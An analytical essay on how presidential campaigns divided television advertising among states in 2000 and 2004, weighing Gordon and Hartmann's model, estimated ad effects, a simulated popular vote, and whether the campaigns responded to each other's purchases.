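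The model has no fixed budget, unlike a Blotto game. Donors keep giving until another dollar would do more good elsewhere, so a candidate raises and spends more when the race is close. This assumption fits parties and outside groups better than it fits Bush and Kerry, whose public grants in 2004 were fixed.

Multiplying both sides of the equation by $1+A$ shows what prices do:

$$\omega(1+A) = R\,\alpha\,P.$$

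When voters see many ads, the left side is roughly the candidate's total spending in the market, and the right side doesn't contain the price. So if the price doubles, the candidate buys about half as many exposures and spends about the same amount. High prices in Florida would therefore have reduced the number of ads there without much changing the state's share of the money. The exact cancellation depends on the logarithm, but Gordon and Hartmann report that their results aren't sensitive to that choice. Price matters more in markets of little electoral value. If even the first exposure is worth less than it costs, the candidate buys nothing, which could explain the states without ads.

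The equation also predicts that the parties will divide their money similarly. In a nearly tied state, $P$ is about the same for both candidates, so the ratio of their spending should be about the same in every such state. The candidates in the model choose at the same time, without seeing each other's plans.

### How well the model fits

It is hard to say how well Gordon and Hartmann's model reproduces actual spending. The overall level fits, as expected, because they estimated financial strength from the candidates' average advertising. They didn't need to solve the model under the Electoral College to make their estimates, and they report no predicted distribution of ads to compare with the real one.

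Some of the results are plausible. For 2000, the states where each candidate had at least a 10% chance of winning include Florida, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, Nevada and New Mexico, which were all battlegrounds.

The 2004 estimates are less convincing. The model gives Kerry only a 16% chance of winning, and its measure of uncertainty is twice as high as in 2000. This is probably because Gordon and Hartmann assume the candidates' expectations were centered on the actual results. Bush won Florida by five points, so the model can explain heavy spending there only if the candidates were very unsure of the result. The candidates may instead have expected a closer race.

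In the model, Bush also has about 10% more financial strength than Kerry in 2004, although Kerry's side spent 20% more in these data. Gordon and Hartmann suggest that Bush had less reason to advertise because the race was less contested. But if one more ad in a close state was worth about the same to both candidates, a less contested race should have reduced Kerry's spending too.

### How much ads change votes

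Gordon and Hartmann estimate that ten more exposures per voter raise a candidate's vote share by about 1.5 percentage points. By the same estimate, 1% more advertising wins about 0.03% more votes. Their earlier paper on the same two elections, *Advertising Effects in Presidential Elections* (2013), found that three states would have changed sides in 2000 if neither candidate had advertised.

More recent estimates are smaller. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports Spenkuch and Toniatti's finding that, in the presidential elections from 2004 to 2012, seeing 21 more Democratic than Republican ads raised the Democratic vote share by 0.3 points. This effect per ad seen is about a tenth of Gordon and Hartmann's figure. The gap would be smaller in heavily contested markets, where an additional ad also has less effect under Gordon and Hartmann's formula. Comparisons of neighboring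 counties on opposite sides of market borders from 2000 to 2016 also suggest a small effect, with a lead of 100 aired ads adding about 0.02 points. In field experiments, the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on vote choice is indistinguishable from zero.

An effect this small can still matter, since Florida's margin in 2000 was a few hundred votes out of about 6 million. But ads alone are unlikely to change the winner in a state like California.

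The size of the effect makes little difference to how the candidates divide their money among markets, because $\alpha$ in the equation above multiplies spending by the same factor in every market. If ads work less well than Gordon and Hartmann thought, the candidates must have valued winning more highly to spend as much as they did.

### A simulated popular vote

Gordon and Hartmann then replaced the Electoral College with a national popular vote and calculated how much the candidates would advertise in each market.

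| | 2000, actual | 2000, popular vote | 2004, actual | 2004, popular vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $117.1 million | $132.3 million | $185.5 million | $85.4 million |
| Average exposures per voter | 91 | 103 | 139 | 65 |
| Standard deviation across markets | 110 | 37 | 231 | 26 |

Under a popular vote, the candidates would have advertised in every market in both 2000 and 2004, and spread their advertising much more evenly. Total spending would have risen by 13% in 2000 but fallen by 54% in 2004. An extra vote is equally useful everywhere under a popular vote, but only if the national result is close. In 2000 the margin was about half a percentage point, and the candidates would have more than doubled their advertising outside the battlegrounds. In 2004 it was about 2.5 points, so they would have cut advertising in the battlegrounds and added little elsewhere.

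Advertising prices matter more under a popular vote than under the Electoral College, where differences in how close and pivotal the states are outweigh differences in price. In the simulated popular vote for 2000, Democratic-leaning markets received 24% fewer exposures, largely because airtime there was more expensive. When Gordon and Hartmann gave the candidates equal financial strength and made prices the same everywhere, advertising became almost uniform, although voters' preferences still varied.

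The even spread contrasts with the simulations by Morales and Thraves, in which strong party leanings led each candidate to campaign for the popular vote in only one large state. The diminishing returns in Gordon and Hartmann make such concentration unattractive, because the first ads in a new market have more effect than additional ads in a market that already has many.

The 54% fall is probably less certain than it looks. Gordon and Hartmann compare simulated spending under a popular vote with actual spending, not with simulated spending under the Electoral College, so errors in the model could account for part of the difference. They also hold the candidates' policies and other campaigning fixed. Their simulated candidates buy airtime market by market, whereas real candidates in a popular-vote election would probably buy more national advertising.

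The conclusions also changed between versions of the paper. According to the abstract of an early version, listed by Columbia as Hartmann (2013), a popular vote would increase both spending and turnout, and candidates would look for cheap places to advertise. Another abstract by Gordon and Hartmann does not mention total spending and emphasizes that left-leaning markets would see fewer ads. The published *Advertising competition in presidential elections* reports that a popular vote would have raised spending in 2000 and lowered it in 2004, and concludes that the Electoral College greatly increases spending in typical elections. It therefore supports the early claim about higher spending only for 2000.

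### Watching the other side's purchases

The 2004 campaigns knew a great deal about each other's advertising and, unlike players in a Blotto game, did not have to guess each other's plans. In late October the Los Angeles Times obtained a schedule from the Bush campaign that covered both sides' ads for the final week. It listed about 35 spots from each side that a viewer in Tampa or Cincinnati might see. Kerry's strategist Tad Devine said that CMAG's spending figures matched the Democrats' own tally.

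The campaigns' reactions to each other could explain why the two parties divided their money so similarly. A manager who sees the other side's ads going unanswered in Ohio might buy more there as insurance. If the parties started with independent plans from the basic Blotto game, a third of one party's money would have to move to match the other's. If each party then closed a quarter of the gap every week, that share would halve weekly and fall to about 4% after three weeks, which is the actual figure for Bush's and Kerry's own ads.

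But seeing the other side's plan can also be a reason to spend elsewhere. In the three-state example, a party that knows its rival's plan gives up one state and wins the other two. In Gordon and Hartmann's model, a rival's ads matter only if they change how close a state is. The leader should respond if a trailing candidate's ads turn a safe state into a close one, and a candidate should stop advertising in a close state if the rival's ads put it out of reach.

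The campaigns didn't match each other dollar for dollar. The Los Angeles Times' *Campaign Ads Highlight Contrasting Approaches* lists spending by the candidates and national parties in ten states from 17 to 24 October. The Democrats spent more in all ten, but their advantage ranged from 7% in Nevada to more than three to one in Minnesota. Bush also stayed on the air in August, when Kerry stopped advertising to save his public grant. This case is useful because Kerry's decision had to do with the timing of the grant, not with polls, but it doesn't show how Bush would have responded in a single state.

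### Matching or reading the same polls

Alternatively, both campaigns may have seen similar polls and made similar decisions without copying each other. The timing of their purchases could help separate the two explanations. Their spending in a state should rise or fall at the same time if both were responding to polls, but if one was copying the other, its changes should come later.

FairVote's weekly figures on Bush's and Kerry's own ads in fourteen states from 26 September to 30 October allow a rough test of whether the campaigns reacted to each other. One candidate would have had to move about 6% of his money between states to match the other's split in each of the first two weeks, and about 8% in each of the next three. The two splits were similar at the start and became slightly less so.

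Changes from one week to the next give little support to either explanation. When one candidate increased a state's share of his spending, the other was no more likely than usual to do the same that week (the correlation was about zero). The correlation between Kerry's changes and Bush's changes a week later was 0.2, and between Bush's changes and Kerry's a week later it was −0.2. Both are weak evidence because the data cover so few weeks.

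In Michigan, the candidates changed their advertising spending in opposite directions two weeks in a row. In the week of 17 October, Bush cut his own spending by a third while Kerry increased his slightly. The following week, Kerry cut his by half and Bush increased his by half.

The spending in New Hampshire looks more like a reaction. The DNC's spending there rose from $84,000 to $382,000 in the week of 17 October, and a week later Progress for America, a pro-Bush group that hadn't advertised in the state during this period, spent $1.1 million. But the group was expanding in several states at about the same time, so it may have already planned the purchase. In Missouri, the figures for the last three days show $360,480 each from Progress for America and the service workers' union SEIU, but an exact match to the dollar is more likely to be a copying error than a reaction.

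Whatever made Bush's and Kerry's plans similar was therefore mostly in place by late September. Both campaigns had been advertising since March, long enough to have matched each other's advertising or to have reached similar plans from the same information. Shared information is the simpler explanation, because both campaigns knew the 2000 results and had months of polls, but the weekly figures can't rule out that they matched each other earlier.

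Daily ad purchases from March onward would better test whether the campaigns were matching each other's advertising or following polls, especially if a researcher could find changes in purchases unrelated to the polls. For example, if an outside group received a large donation and bought ads in one state, a campaign that was matching would respond there even if the polls hadn't moved, while one that was following polls would wait until they did. The campaigns' private polls would also help, since two campaigns can respond differently to the same public poll if their own numbers disagree.

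### Bush's advertising in California in 2000

The clearest case of one campaign not responding to the other's advertising was in California in 2000. Bush and the RNC spent $11.5 million there in pursuit of its 54 electoral votes, while Gore and the DNC spent nothing. In Florida, Bush and the RNC spent only a little more, $14.6 million, and Gore and the DNC spent $7.7 million, according to the Brennan Center's *Monday Morning Quarterbacking In 2 States* (2000).

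Bush's effort in California was sustained and visible. He and his party spent more there than in any other state in each of the last four weeks, according to the Brennan Center's *Presidential Profile*. Pro-Bush spending in California had reached $5.5 million by 24 October, less than half of the final total. Groups supporting Gore spent about $94,000 in the state over the whole campaign.

The money Bush spent in California could have been useful elsewhere. The Brennan Center reported that in the week ending 24 October, viewers in Portland, Oregon, saw 642 ads for Gore and 311 for Bush, and that Gore also had large advertising leads in Philadelphia, Detroit and Seattle. Gore's use of cheaper daytime slots explains part of the difference, but the Brennan Center also cited Bush's California spending. Gore carried Oregon, Wisconsin and New Mexico by less than half a percentage point each.

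Gore had weeks to respond to Bush's advertising in California but ran none of his own there, so the campaigns were not simply matching each other's spending. Bush may have hoped to force Gore to defend the state, as well as to win it, but forcing him to defend it depended on Gore responding.

Polls that both campaigns read also can't explain the difference, unless the campaigns drew different conclusions from them. In Strömberg's model, both candidates still had a reason to campaign in California in mid-September. By late October, Gore was evidently confident of winning there, while Bush still thought he had a chance.

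A head start for Gore in California explains well why he spent nothing there, since a candidate with a safe lead doesn't need to advertise. It explains Bush's spending there only if he underestimated the lead. Differing valuations explain Gore's choice less well, because they predict that the favorite, who values the state more, will almost always spend something there. In the basic Blotto game, Bush's spending could be an ordinary random draw, but Gore would very rarely spend nothing in the largest state.

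*Blotto Politics* includes a case in which each party gradually learns what the other has spent, and this case fits Gore's response better. Once Bush had spent money in California, he couldn't move it, and Gore could use his own money in closer states.

Gordon and Hartmann's model doesn't account for Bush's spending either. Its errors for him are large in every California market in 2000, which suggests that he may have misjudged his chances of winning the state.
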